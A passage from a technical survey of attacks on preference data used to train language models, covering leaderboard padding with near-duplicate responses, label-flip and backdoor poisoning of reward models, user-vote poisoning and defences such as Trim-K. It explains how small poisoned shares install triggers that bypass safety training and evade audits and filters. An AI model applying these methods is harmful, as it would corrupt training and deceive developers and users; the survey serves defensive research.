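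Oyarhoseini and colleagues also removed the most influential model from their Arena dataset, along with 6.2% of the votes. This changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. The same test on MT-Bench, a smaller set of human judgements, removed 30% of the votes but changed no ranks. Sensitivity to one competitor under the Bradley–Terry model therefore depends on the data and on how close the scores are.

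### What a larger leaderboard would require

For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not interfere with the live rankings. Their dataset is similar in size to some of Arena's specialised leaderboards but much smaller than its main text leaderboard. They put the main leaderboard's size at over five million votes, and it had reached 9.2 million by late November 2026.

In the test, the number of manipulated votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. A leaderboard with twice as many votes takes about twice as many to manipulate, so size gives some protection, but not a dramatic amount. For nomination, the votes on each copy grew with the dataset, while the limit stayed at ten copies. If visitors supply those votes, the attacker's own effort may hardly increase.

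This test varied the number of votes but kept the number of models at 55, while the main text leaderboard has 427. Under the lead-change rule, a given gap in average win rate becomes a larger gap in total wins as the number of opponents grows, so the number of copies must grow too. Matching the effect of ten copies among 55 models would take about 78 copies among 427. At the average number of votes per model, those copies would need about 3.4 million votes.

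Arena's weighting could reduce that number. Since July 2025, Arena has weighted each vote in inverse proportion to how often contests like it appear, so that models with few votes are represented fairly. A new copy with few votes would count for more than its vote total suggests. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes for a listing. If the weighting fully compensated for the copies' low vote counts, 78 copies could have the same effect with 78,000 votes, although the scores would be much noisier.

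The same policy makes entering that many copies difficult. It admits only publicly available models from their original developers, so a company could not openly submit a competitor's model under another name. The company could more easily choose one of its own weaker models that the target does well against, and submit variants of that.

### Giving less weight to wins by low-ranked models

The simplest defence that Fleisig and colleagues propose is to stop anyone from submitting many similar models at once. They also tested a change to the fit, based on a variant of Borda's rule called the harmonic rule. It gives a candidate $1/r$ points for being in position $r$ on a ballot, whereas Borda's rule gives one point for each candidate ranked below.

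Suppose 30% of voters prefer $A$ to $B$ and 70% prefer $B$ to $A$. Someone then nominates two more candidates, whom the first group ranks between $A$ and $B$ and the second group ranks below both. Under Borda's rule, $A$ leads $B$ by three points on 30% of ballots and trails by one on the rest, so $A$ wins. Under the harmonic rule, $A$ leads by less than one point on 30% of ballots, however many candidates come between them, and trails by half a point on the rest, so $B$ always wins. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence from two Pacific island countries that fits this reasoning. Strategic nomination works in Kiribati, which has used Borda's rule, and seems far less effective in Nauru, which uses the harmonic version.

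Leaderboard voters do not submit full rankings, so the researchers used one overall ranking of the models by head-to-head results. A win by the model in position $r$ counts for

$$(1-h) + \frac{h}{r}$$

where $h$ sets the strength of the change. At $h = 0.75$, a win by the top model counts fully, a win by the second counts for 0.63 and a win by the tenth for 0.33. Kendall's $\tau$, in the last column below, measures agreement with the ordinary ranking and equals 1 when the two orders are identical.

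| Strength $h$ | Largest gain (places) | Average best gain (places) | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 2.74 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 | 2.74 | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 2.63 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2.81 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 | 4.39 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a strength of 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8. But the average gain rises slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81, so the defence limits extreme cases without making the typical model harder to promote. A strength of 0.5 looks at least as good, since it lowers both the largest and the average gain and changes the original ranking less. The differences in average gain are small enough to be due to chance, except at full strength, where copying becomes clearly more effective.

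The weighting also favours models that are already ahead. If the top two models split their contests with each other evenly, a fit to those contests alone at $h = 0.75$ would give the first a 62% chance of winning, a lead of about 82 points. Because the method uses one overall ranking instead of each voter's ballot, the guarantee in the election example no longer holds. The researchers tried separate rankings for groups of voters, but using more groups left fewer votes in each and made the results less stable.

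### When the items are responses to one prompt

Models on a leaderboard may not fit on a single scale because the questions vary as well as the voters. For example, one model may be better at code and another at Hungarian. According to AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, which describes another release of Arena votes, different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. When annotators compare responses to one prompt, the question does not vary, so a reversal can persist with unlimited data only if the annotators disagree. We therefore cannot estimate from the leaderboard results how often a response could be promoted this way.

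Copying has more effect when the candidate set is small. One extra response in a set of four makes up the same share as about 14 extra models on a leaderboard of 55. The response is also much easier to produce, since a paraphrase takes seconds to write and does not have to be publicly available for 30 days. But the developer's annotators must still compare it with the other responses.

The consequences also differ, because training a language model uses the scores, not the ranks. The 12-point swing in the example above equals 0.07 on the reward scale. At $\beta = 5$, it would shift two equally likely answers to a split of about 59% to 41%. A large change in leaderboard rank can therefore correspond to a modest change in a trained model's outputs.

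## Preference poisoning: false labels and planted comparisons

Padding changes which responses annotators compare. Most published attacks on preference data instead reverse labels or plant complete comparisons, including the prompt, responses and label. Researchers call these attacks preference poisoning and have tested them on full-size language models. Nobody appears to have done such tests for padding, so studies of poisoning give a better idea of how much data an attacker needs and what a developer might notice.

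### The first attacks

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied an annotator who can reverse labels but cannot change the responses. Their method, RankPoison, aimed to make a model write longer answers, which take more computation to produce, by reversing 5% of the labels in a dataset about harmless answers. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than a model trained on the original labels for 73% of test prompts, and the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell by only one percentage point, so a developer who checked accuracy would have seen little change.

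Other attacks install a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the prompt contains a trigger. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Rando and Tramèr added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the labels so that harmful answers were marked as preferred. Anyone who knew the word could then bypass the model's safety training.

Later work lowered the share of data an attacker must corrupt. *SAFER*, a study of safety in reward models, reports that the attacks in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) could succeed by reversing only 0.3% of labels. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (2025) found that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to install a backdoor through DPO. Attacks on methods that use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the model on a separate reward, needed at least 4%.

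*Best-of-Venom* (2024) planted comparisons that promoted a chosen entity, instead of reversing existing ones. One of the datasets it targeted had 349,000 comparisons from Reddit. PoisonBench then turned such attacks into a standard test. According to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), PoisonBench showed that small amounts of poisoned data could make models less helpful, harmless and truthful.

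These percentages are not directly comparable, because making a model misbehave after one trigger is a narrower goal than changing the length of all its answers, and each experiment used different models and data.

### How many planted comparisons are enough

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how few comparisons an attacker must add to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. Let $\bar D$ be the existing data, $D$ the planted comparisons, $\pi^\dagger$ the chosen policy and $L$ the training method. The problem is then

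$$\min_D |D| \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\pi^\dagger - L(\bar D \cup D)\|_1 \le \epsilon$$

The theory assumes a very capable attacker who knows the existing data and the training method. The attacker can also write a pair of responses whose features (the numbers that represent a text inside the model) differ in any way they choose.

The reward is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose that the weights $\omega^\dagger$ would produce the chosen policy. At those weights, the existing comparisons pull the fit towards some other answer, and the planted ones have to balance that pull. If $\omega^\dagger$ puts the preferred response in a planted comparison ahead by $x$, the comparison contributes

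$$\frac{x}{1+e^x}$$

A planted comparison contributes little when the gap is small, and also when the gap is large, because the reward then already agrees with the label. The contribution peaks at about 0.28, when $x$ is about 1.28. The number of planted comparisons the attacker needs is therefore roughly the existing data's opposing contribution along $\omega^\dagger$, divided by 0.28.

In the worst case, every existing comparison opposes the target. For single-turn chat with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, Nika and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at most

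$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2 + 2\bar n\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28}$$

comparisons, rounded up. Here $\bar n$ is the number of existing comparisons and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. With $\lambda = 1$, weights of length one and 1,000 existing comparisons, the limit is about 7,200. That is too loose to serve as a practical budget, but it shows what matters: the size of the existing dataset and how extreme the target reward is.

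This bound gives a number of added comparisons that is always enough, but an attacker may need far fewer if most of the existing data concerns other subjects and does not work against the target. The bound therefore does not establish that an attacker must add comparisons in proportion to the original dataset, which is how Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) interpret it in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*.

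For DPO there is also a lower bound. Writing $\theta^\dagger$ for the parameters of the chosen policy, $\theta_\mu$ for those of the starting model and $\epsilon'$ for the tolerance on parameters, the attacker needs at least

$$2\left\lceil \frac{\lambda}{0.56}\big(\|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\| - \sqrt{\epsilon'}\big)^2 \right\rceil - \bar n$$

comparisons. The more the attacker wants to change the model, the more data the attack takes. With no existing data, Nika and colleagues prove a matching upper bound. With a large existing dataset, however, the lower bound falls below zero and rules nothing out.

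They conclude that DPO resists attack better than RLHF when the target is far from the starting model. In the backdoor experiments, however, attacking DPO took an eighth as much poisoned data as attacking RLHF. Both findings can be right, because a backdoor changes little of the model's behaviour and the theoretical comparison is not very informative about such small changes.

The attack sets in the proofs consist of identical comparisons, so a search for repeated records would expose them. The attacker also chooses the labels to serve the attack's target, regardless of what annotators would prefer.

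### Choosing which labels to flip

An annotator who can only reverse labels is limited to the comparisons already in the dataset. Yang and colleagues show that this limit makes the effect of each reversal unusually easy to predict. They study DPO with fixed features, so training adjusts only the weights on those features.

Let $v$ be the difference in features between the preferred and the rejected response, and $z$ the model's current margin between them. The original record contributes $-\beta(1-\sigma(z))v$ to the gradient of the loss, and the reversed record contributes $\beta\sigma(z)v$. In this section's DPO formulas, $\beta$ scales the margin. Subtracting one from the other leaves

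$$\beta v$$

whatever the margin is. The attacker can therefore calculate every reversal's effect before training starts. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target parameters. The attack succeeds exactly if the attacker finds a set of reversals whose effects add up to $-g^\dagger$.

Finding the smallest such set is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. The first treats the search as a lattice problem and aims for the fewest reversals, but it is practical only for small datasets. The second adds reversals one at a time, each time choosing the one whose direction is closest to that of the remaining gap.

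They tested both methods on 50 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, the Reddit dataset that *Best-of-Venom* had also used. Both recovered all seven reversals that defined the target. Retraining on the altered data gave a policy 0.224 away from the clean one, about 19 times its distance from the target. The lattice method took about 0.7 seconds and the step-by-step method about 0.00014 seconds.

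The targets in this experiment were easier than those a real attacker might choose. The researchers picked a random set of labels to reverse, worked out the policy it would produce and tested whether the methods could find the set, so a solution always existed. For an arbitrary target, there may be no set of reversals that works.

Yang and colleagues also prove when an attack cannot work. Each reversal shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so an attack that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ needs at least

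$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

reversals. A sharper condition takes account of direction. No attack with $K$ reversals can succeed if

$$(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where $B$ is the size of the largest shift and $\mu$ measures how closely the two most similar shifts align. Suppose that $g^\dagger$ is ten times as large as $B$ and the attacker tolerates no error. If some shifts align perfectly, the condition rules out attacks with fewer than ten reversals. If all the shifts are at right angles, it rules out attacks with fewer than 100.

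In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) started with an attack that already works and asked how many of its label reversals were unnecessary. For a fixed set of comparisons and fixed features, the labels affect the learned reward only through one total. Each comparison adds to it the difference in features between its two responses, multiplied by the share of annotators who prefer the first. Two sets of labels with the same total produce the same reward, so an attacker can look for the one that needs the fewest reversals.

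With a free score for each response, this total is simply each response's number of wins.

If $d$ lists the changes to the labels in the original attack and $P$ keeps only the part of $d$ that affects the reward, the cheapest equivalent attack costs at least

$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty}$$

where the cost is the sum of the changes in the label shares. In simulations, the actual cost lay between this bound and a rough upper estimate three to four times as high. The savings grew with the number of comparisons per feature, because a larger dataset offers more ways to reach the same total. A reward model with more features was harder to attack cheaply.

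Kusaka and colleagues then applied the method to the 5% of labels that RankPoison had reversed. It removed 8 to 13% of the reversals on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and 20 to 30% on one of about 161,000. On the larger dataset, this also weakened the attack. For the smallest model, the original attack had made answers 55% longer on average, and the version with fewer reversals made them only 27% longer.

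### Votes from ordinary users

An attacker may not need to be an annotator, because some companies train their models on feedback from users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a single user could do with only prompts and votes. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes that statement when it appears. The model generates every response in the data.

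In one test, the false statement described an invented animal. The researchers used a method that learns from upvotes and downvotes to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from the attacker. When given a true and a false statement about the animal, the original model chose the false one 5% of the time. The poisoned model chose it 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the prompts the attacker used. Poisoning hardly changed the model's score on a general knowledge test.

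Adding more honest feedback did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects, so it does not counter the false claim. This fits the theory of planted comparisons, in which the effect depends on the balance between opposing pulls. By the same reasoning, a large dataset does little to protect a padded prompt if the other records concern unrelated prompts.

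The attack was much weaker when the model wrote its own answers. For the invented animal and the financial news, it had no effect with the amounts of poisoned data used in the main tests. In a preliminary run in which half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. The model learned insecure programming habits more easily, and they appeared in 60% of its solutions with only 200 poisoned examples. With DPO the effect was also small, at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

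*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preference and behaviour. After DPO on data with 10% poisoned pairs, two models preferred the attacker's response on nearly all of those pairs but produced such responses much less often on new prompts. A padding attack that reverses two rewards could likewise change what a model writes less than one would expect from the rewards.

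### Correct labels on altered images

The published attack most similar to padding involves images. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) used only correct labels to attack models that answer questions about pictures. In one test, the planted records show green traffic lights, and the response "green" is correctly labeled as better than "red". The attacker changes each picture too slightly for people to notice. After DPO on the mixed data, the model calls red lights green, even in unaltered pictures.

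With 2% of the data poisoned, the attack worked on 98% of test pictures of red lights. Similar attacks made a model name the wrong politician in 80% of pictures with 2% of the data poisoned, and the wrong car colour in 67% with 5% poisoned. Reversing labels outright worked about as well, succeeding on 99%, 84% and 64% of pictures respectively. When the researchers replaced their calculated changes with random ones of the same maximum size, the attack succeeded at most 2.5% of the time.

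This shows that preference data can be unsafe even when its labels are correct. It is only indirect evidence about padding, because the two attacks work differently. The altered pictures exploit how a particular network processes images, and the attacker needs a copy of the initial model to calculate the changes. The attack would work even if annotators agreed about every picture. Padding needs no access to the model, but in the standard pairwise fit it needs annotators who disagree, unless it relies on luck.

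### What padding gives up and what it avoids

The three-answer counterexample lets us compare directly how much each attack requires. If annotators have cast 100 votes on each pair of responses, the target $b$ trails the rival $a$ by about nine wins.

- Reversing five votes between $a$ and $b$ is enough to put $b$ first, because each reversal takes a win from $a$ and gives it to $b$.
- Planting false votes between $a$ and $b$ takes about nine, since each adds a win for $b$ and leaves those of $a$ alone.
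- Padding with a copy of $c$ takes about 96 honest votes, 48 between the copy and $a$ and 48 between the copy and $b$. In each set of 48, $b$ gains only about nine more wins than $a$.

This attacker therefore needs roughly ten to twenty times as many records with honest labels as with false ones. Honest labels also limit what the attacker can achieve, because padding cannot create a preference that nobody holds, whereas enough false votes can put any response first, even one that every annotator dislikes.

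In return, the attacker leaves no wrong label to find. The table shows what a developer would see under each attack if a second group of annotators checked a sample of the labels.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | False labels | Share of data | How far it steers | What a label audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flips, Wang and colleagues | Labels | Yes | 5% | Longer answers on 73% of prompts | Reversed labels, mostly on close calls |
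| Backdoor, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* | Prompts and labels | Yes | 0.5% | Harmful behaviour after a trigger | Reversed labels on prompts with the trigger |
| Planted comparisons, Nika and colleagues | Whole comparisons | Where the target requires them | Depends on the target and existing data | In theory, any policy the model can represent | Labels that annotators reject |
| User votes, Hillel and colleagues | Prompts and votes | Yes | 1–10% | False option chosen 51–81% of the time, but much weaker in most open answers | Upvotes for false or unsafe answers |
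| Altered images, Jian and Yang | Images | No | 2–5% | Chosen error on up to 98% of target images | Nothing |
| Padding | Set of responses | No | 24% of one prompt's votes in the counterexample | Reorders answers on which annotators disagree | Nothing |

The share for padding is a fraction of one prompt's votes, while the others are fractions of whole datasets. In a dataset with thousands of prompts, 96 extra votes would be a tiny fraction, but they would mainly affect the prompt they were added to and similar ones.

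A label audit is also less reliable against false labels than the table may suggest. Wu and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for checking preferences, because they are subjective, and that people often give feedback anonymously. RankPoison chose pairs that a clean reward model scored almost equally, so a second annotator might well agree with the reversed label. In the counterexample, five reversed votes would change the split between $a$ and $b$ from 64–36 to 59–41, which an audit of a small sample could easily miss. Padding therefore has the greatest advantage in secrecy when false labels would be obvious, as with factual errors. It works best on contested questions, but its advantage in secrecy is smallest there because false labels are also hard to detect.

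The added responses remain visible in the data, so a search for similar texts might find what a label audit cannot.

### Why defences against false labels miss padding

Many robust versions of DPO assume that annotators sometimes give the wrong label by accident. If this happens with probability $e$, a true win rate $p$ appears in the data as $q = (1-e)p + e(1-p)$. A developer who knows $e$ can recover the true rate:

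$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{q - \frac{1}{2}}{1-2e}$$

This correction moves every win rate away from 50% by the same factor, so it preserves the order of the totals on padded data, including any reversal. In the counterexample with one copy of $c$, correcting for an imagined error rate of 10% would increase the lead of $b$ over $a$ by a quarter.

Filters remove suspicious records before training. *SAFER* lists several that use rules of thumb or the combined judgement of several models. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* found that its attacks could evade existing anomaly detection methods, so filters can fail even against the false labels they are designed to catch. Padding adds no false labels for a filter to remove, and the filter may discard honest minority votes instead.

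A filter that removes every vote contradicting the majority on its pair can make matters worse. Before padding, each response in the counterexample wins one majority contest, so the three are tied. After someone adds a copy of $c$, $b$ beats both versions and has two wins. Each version of $c$ has one and a half, counting their contest with each other as a tie, and $a$ has one. The filter therefore turns $b$'s modest lead into a clear one.

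Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) designed Trim-K, a defence against deliberately reversed labels, in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The developer supplies an upper limit $K$ on the number of reversed labels. Trim-K then discards the $K$ comparisons whose reversal could change the model most, whether or not anyone has tampered with them. These are the pairs whose two responses differ most in their features. A softer version keeps the pairs but gives them less weight.

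For features of fixed meaning, they prove that the gradient stays within a set distance of the gradient on clean data. The distance has two parts, the error from discarding good comparisons and the effect of the reversals that remain. The second part is at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta(K)}{N-K}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\delta(K)$ is the largest possible effect of reversing any comparison that the method keeps.

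Trim-K worked well against an attack on the most influential pairs. With 30% of 160,000 labels reversed, it reduced divergence from the clean policy by 0.137, to 0.018. It helped much less against the researchers' own targeted attack, where adding trimming to a penalty on large changes reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118. At lower rates of attack, the harm from losing good data could exceed the benefit of trimming.

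The guarantee takes the set of comparisons as given and measures how close the result is to what training on their correct labels would produce. On padded data, every label is already correct, so the right value of $K$ is zero and Trim-K becomes ordinary DPO. It then fully meets its goal, but $b$ stays in first place. A higher $K$ would not single out the copies, because a copy differs from the other responses about as much as its original does. Trim-K would therefore tend to keep or remove the comparisons of both together.

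Other corruption-robust methods could, in principle, treat the padded comparisons themselves as the corruption, since someone added them to distort the result. But such methods can tolerate only a limited share of bad records. If annotators compare every pair equally often, one copy in a set of $n$ original responses is involved in a share

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

of the comparisons. With three originals that is half, and with nine it is still a fifth. The records also look like the rest of the data. The same annotators made them, with the same tastes, so a test for labels that fit the population badly has no reason to reject them.

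Methods designed for changes in the data distribution are more relevant, because padding is such a change. They might limit the damage if the developer allows for a large enough shift. In the counterexample, adding one copy raises the share of responses that express $c$ from a third to a half, so allowing for a shift of a few percentage points would not be enough. A developer who allowed for any mix of responses would still have to decide which mix should determine the ranking.

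## A feedback pipeline with ranked lists: what padding would require

Padding works only if someone can put extra responses in front of a developer's annotators. How hard that is depends on how the developer collects its data, which few companies explain in detail. OpenAI did so early on in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

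OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Customers submitted four-fifths of them, and OpenAI's labelers, a team of about 40 contractors, wrote the rest. The responses came from OpenAI's models. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine responses, and the researchers split each ranking into every possible pair, so four responses gave 6 pairs and nine gave 36.

Pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each of a prompt's $K$ responses could come up in $K-1$ separate updates. They therefore processed all the pairs from a prompt together and divided the loss by the number of pairs:

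$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$$

The sum over pairs in the ranking is divided by the number of pairs, $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$, so a prompt with nine responses counts about as much as a prompt with four. This division limits the effect of padding a list, though Ouyang and colleagues do not present it as a defence against manipulation.

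### Five answers and four paraphrases

Suppose a prompt has five distinct answers, and someone adds four paraphrases of one of them.

| Pairs | Five responses | Nine responses |
|---|---|---|
| Between two of the other four answers | 6 (60%) | 6 (17%) |
| Between another answer and a version of the padded one | 4 (40%) | 20 (56%) |
| Between two versions of the padded answer | 0 | 10 (28%) |
| Total | 10 | 36 |

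Before padding, each of the other four answers had four comparisons, one of them against the padded answer. After padding, each has eight, five of them against versions of the padded answer, so its score depends mostly on how it compares with that one answer.

OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark responses of similar quality as ties, and it dropped the ties before training. Labelers would probably tie many of the paraphrases with each other, which would remove up to 10 of the 36 pairs. That gives little protection, because those pairs don't directly affect the order of the other answers, and the 20 harmful pairs, which compare a paraphrase with another answer, would remain.

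One labeler's ranking can't produce a reversal, however, because padding changes the order only where labelers disagree. OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but this figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from differences in taste and how much from mistakes.

If several labelers with different tastes rank the same padded list, dividing by 36 does not help. It shrinks every term in that prompt's loss by the same factor, so the scores that minimize the loss do not change.

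### What the equal weighting limits

The division matters when the reward model learns from many similar prompts, only some of them padded. Suppose the visitors from the Paris experiment act as labelers and rank lists of travel descriptions, each with one answer about romance, one about art, one about food, and two poor answers that everyone puts last. Suppose also that the reward model gives all answers of one kind the same score. Without padding, romance leads art by 0.1 in total wins per list.

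Someone now adds four paraphrases of the food answer to a share $f$ of the lists. In a padded list, each pair counts for 1/36 instead of 1/10, but the romance and art answers each face food five times instead of once. A matchup with food therefore carries this much weight relative to a matchup between two other answers:

$$\frac{\frac{1-f}{10} + \frac{5f}{36}}{\frac{1-f}{10} + \frac{f}{36}}$$

Art does 0.3 better than romance against food and 0.4 worse on everything else, so the two tie when this ratio reaches 4/3, which happens when about a quarter of the lists are padded. Without the division, the ratio would be $1 + 4f$, and padding one list in twelve would be enough for a tie. In this example, equal weighting roughly triples the number of lists an attacker has to pad.

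Weighting every list equally prevents a few long lists from outweighing the rest, but it doesn't help if most lists on a subject contain the same repetition. Such widespread repetition is more likely to be accidental than the result of an attack, because a model that tends to give one answer will tend to give it on every similar prompt.

### From the rankings to the trained model

This calculation assumes that the reward model treats all food answers as one kind. A real reward model scores the response together with the prompt, so it may score a food answer highly for one city and poorly for another. Each InstructGPT response also appeared in only one list, so that list's pairs, 36 at most, came from very few judgements, perhaps a single person's. Padding one list could then have no visible effect. But if the model does generalise, padding would also affect prompts that nobody padded. The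 small networks in the Paris experiment generalised within a single prompt, but it is untested whether a large reward model generalises in the same way across prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues offer some evidence that their reward models learned tastes the labelers shared. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the labelers left out and 72.4% on those in the training data. But this small difference doesn't rule out the disagreement that padding exploits. If each group contained the same mixture of tastes, the reward model would predict a new group about as well as the old ones, even on questions that divided the labelers within every group.

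The choice of pairs can strengthen or weaken the effect. Using every pair from a list gives each response the same number of comparisons. If a developer drew ten pairs at random from the padded list, each of the other answers would still face the padded answer in five of every eight comparisons on average. To restore the original balance, the developer would have to count all versions of the padded answer as one answer when drawing pairs.

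The last stage of training magnifies any remaining differences in reward. OpenAI multiplied its penalty for drifting from the starting model by 0.02, which corresponds to $\beta = 50$ in the formula for the optimal policy, ten times the value in the earlier examples. If the starting model gave two answers equally often and one had a reward just 0.1 higher, the optimal policy would give that one about 150 times as often. OpenAI's training probably stopped well short of this optimum, since it used only about eight sampled responses per prompt. The main InstructGPT models also continued to learn from ordinary text. Even so, training could turn a reversal too small to notice in the rewards into an obvious one in the model's answers.

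### Who could have padded OpenAI's lists

OpenAI's models generated all the responses, so customers and labelers could not simply add one. An employee who ran the sampling could have added one, as could anyone who gained access to the stored responses before the labelers saw them.

Customers had a weaker, indirect route through their prompts. A customer could have asked for travel descriptions in a way that led the model to write about food repeatedly. OpenAI limited each customer to about 200 prompts, but in the travel example that would be enough to pad a quarter of the subject's 800 prompts. The labelers would be a harder problem because they judged each response by what its prompt requested. If the prompt asked for restaurants, labelers would reward descriptions of restaurants, and their judgments would be weak evidence of what people want from an open request. So the prompt would have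 to encourage repetition without appearing to ask for it.

Padding could also happen by accident, without any such skill, because several samples from one model could easily repeat an answer. Most of the responses came from models that OpenAI had trained on written demonstrations, and some came from later versions trained with the learned reward. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, but they don't describe a similar step for responses.

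### Who chooses the responses now

Companies still buy human comparisons. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a typical small contract as costing about $500,000, with data delivered weekly over six weeks. The most useful comparisons are between responses from the developer's own recent models, because models write differently. When the developer's models generate the responses and the vendor's staff only judge them, the vendor has less opportunity to pad than if it supplied both responses and labels, although its staff may still write the prompts. Outsiders can't easily check how common this arrangement is. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

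Some companies learn from the choices of ordinary users. Midjourney, an image generator, shows several images for each request and trains on the one the user selects. The company's model again generates the candidates, so a user can't add a copy. But because each user picks one image from several, two near-identical images could split the support of the people who like them.

Public datasets give outsiders more influence. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) used a training set of about 796,000 comparisons from eight sources. UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged answers from various models, supplies 43% of them. Another 12% come from Reddit, where the public wrote the responses. The people who assembled each source chose its candidate responses, and whoever combines the sources inherits those choices. Someone who persuaded a developer to include a new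 source could decide how many versions of each answer that source contained.

In many of these datasets, each record has only two responses, so an attacker would have to add comparisons instead of lengthening a list. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons for 5,323 prompts, or about two per prompt. *AdaJudge* (2026) reports about 40,500 pairs in HelpSteer3, a set of human judgements from Nvidia. Jiang and colleagues say that such datasets typically have three annotators per item. Three votes are too few to show whether an answer wins 45% or 64% of the time, so an attacker couldn't use these datasets to choose which response to copy. The developer would find it just as hard to identify the prompts on which people disagree.

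Much of the new data comes from AI judges. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs $1 or more and an AI comparison less than one cent. A supplier who lengthened 200 lists from five responses to nine would create 5,200 extra comparisons. These would cost at least $5,200 if people judged each pair separately, but less than $52 with an AI judge. The supplier might be able to bill the developer for them. Producing the 800 paraphrases would cost very little. Cost is therefore a minor obstacle compared with getting the responses into the data.

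#### One pair from many responses

An AI judge can also score each response on its own. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of how to choose which responses to compare, the judge rates every response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and how well it follows instructions. Xu, Turki and colleagues used the same four ratings to train an open Swiss language model in *Apertus 1.5* (2026). They took prompts from a public dataset, discarded its responses and labels, and had 24 models, from very small to very large, write new responses. For each prompt, they kept only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which gave them about 246,000 pairs for DPO.

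Under this rule, the nine-response list yields one pair instead of 36. Padding a middling answer does nothing, because none of its versions ranks first or last. If all nine responses are equally good and the judge's errors are independent, a version of the padded answer comes first 56% of the time, but one comes last just as often, so the extra chances cancel out. An answer close to the best gains more, since its versions have several chances to come first and seldom come last.

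Someone could still exploit the rule by adding a single terrible response. It would become the lowest-scoring response, and the one that had been the worst would drop out of training, so the model would no longer learn to avoid that earlier response. These effects follow from the rule, but Xu and colleagues did not test them.

#### Fresh samples

The Apertus researchers then trained each size of the model on responses it wrote during training. The smaller model produced 12 responses to each prompt and the larger one eight. An AI judge scored them for helpfulness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst and updated the model before it answered the next batch. People outside the project could not insert a response into this loop, and could affect the candidates only by influencing the prompts or the model's earlier training.

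Responses can still repeat by accident because all 12 come from one model. If 11 of them give the same answer, the one that differs will enter training only if the judge rates it best or worst. When the judge rates the other 11 about equally, the training pair may contrast two wordings of the same answer, in which case the model learns about phrasing.

#### Checks and rubrics

When a program scores each response separately, a correct answer gets the same reward whether it appears once or ten times, so padding can't change that reward. Before the preference stage, Apertus trained on about 349,000 samples with rewards of this kind, using programs that compared mathematical answers with known solutions, ran code on test cases and checked whether responses followed explicit instructions. Some training algorithms subtract the average reward of the responses sampled for a prompt. Copies can change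 that average, but they can't put a lower-scoring response above a higher-scoring one.

Rubrics extend this approach to open-ended requests. A language model writes a list of criteria for a prompt, and a judge checks each response against them. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five mysterious artifacts for an exhibition. The rubric requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, with a short account of its history. If the judge sees one response at a time, the other responses don't affect the score, so someone who wanted to favour an answer would do better to influence the rubric than to add paraphrases.

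### Records, limits and trusted sources

A developer who can't control every response can at least record its source. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* highlights PRISM, a dataset that records demographic details for 1,500 participants in 75 countries who judged responses from 21 models. Such records help a developer see whether annotators disagree. To detect padding, the developer also needs to know which model or person produced each response, who submitted it and which list it belonged to.

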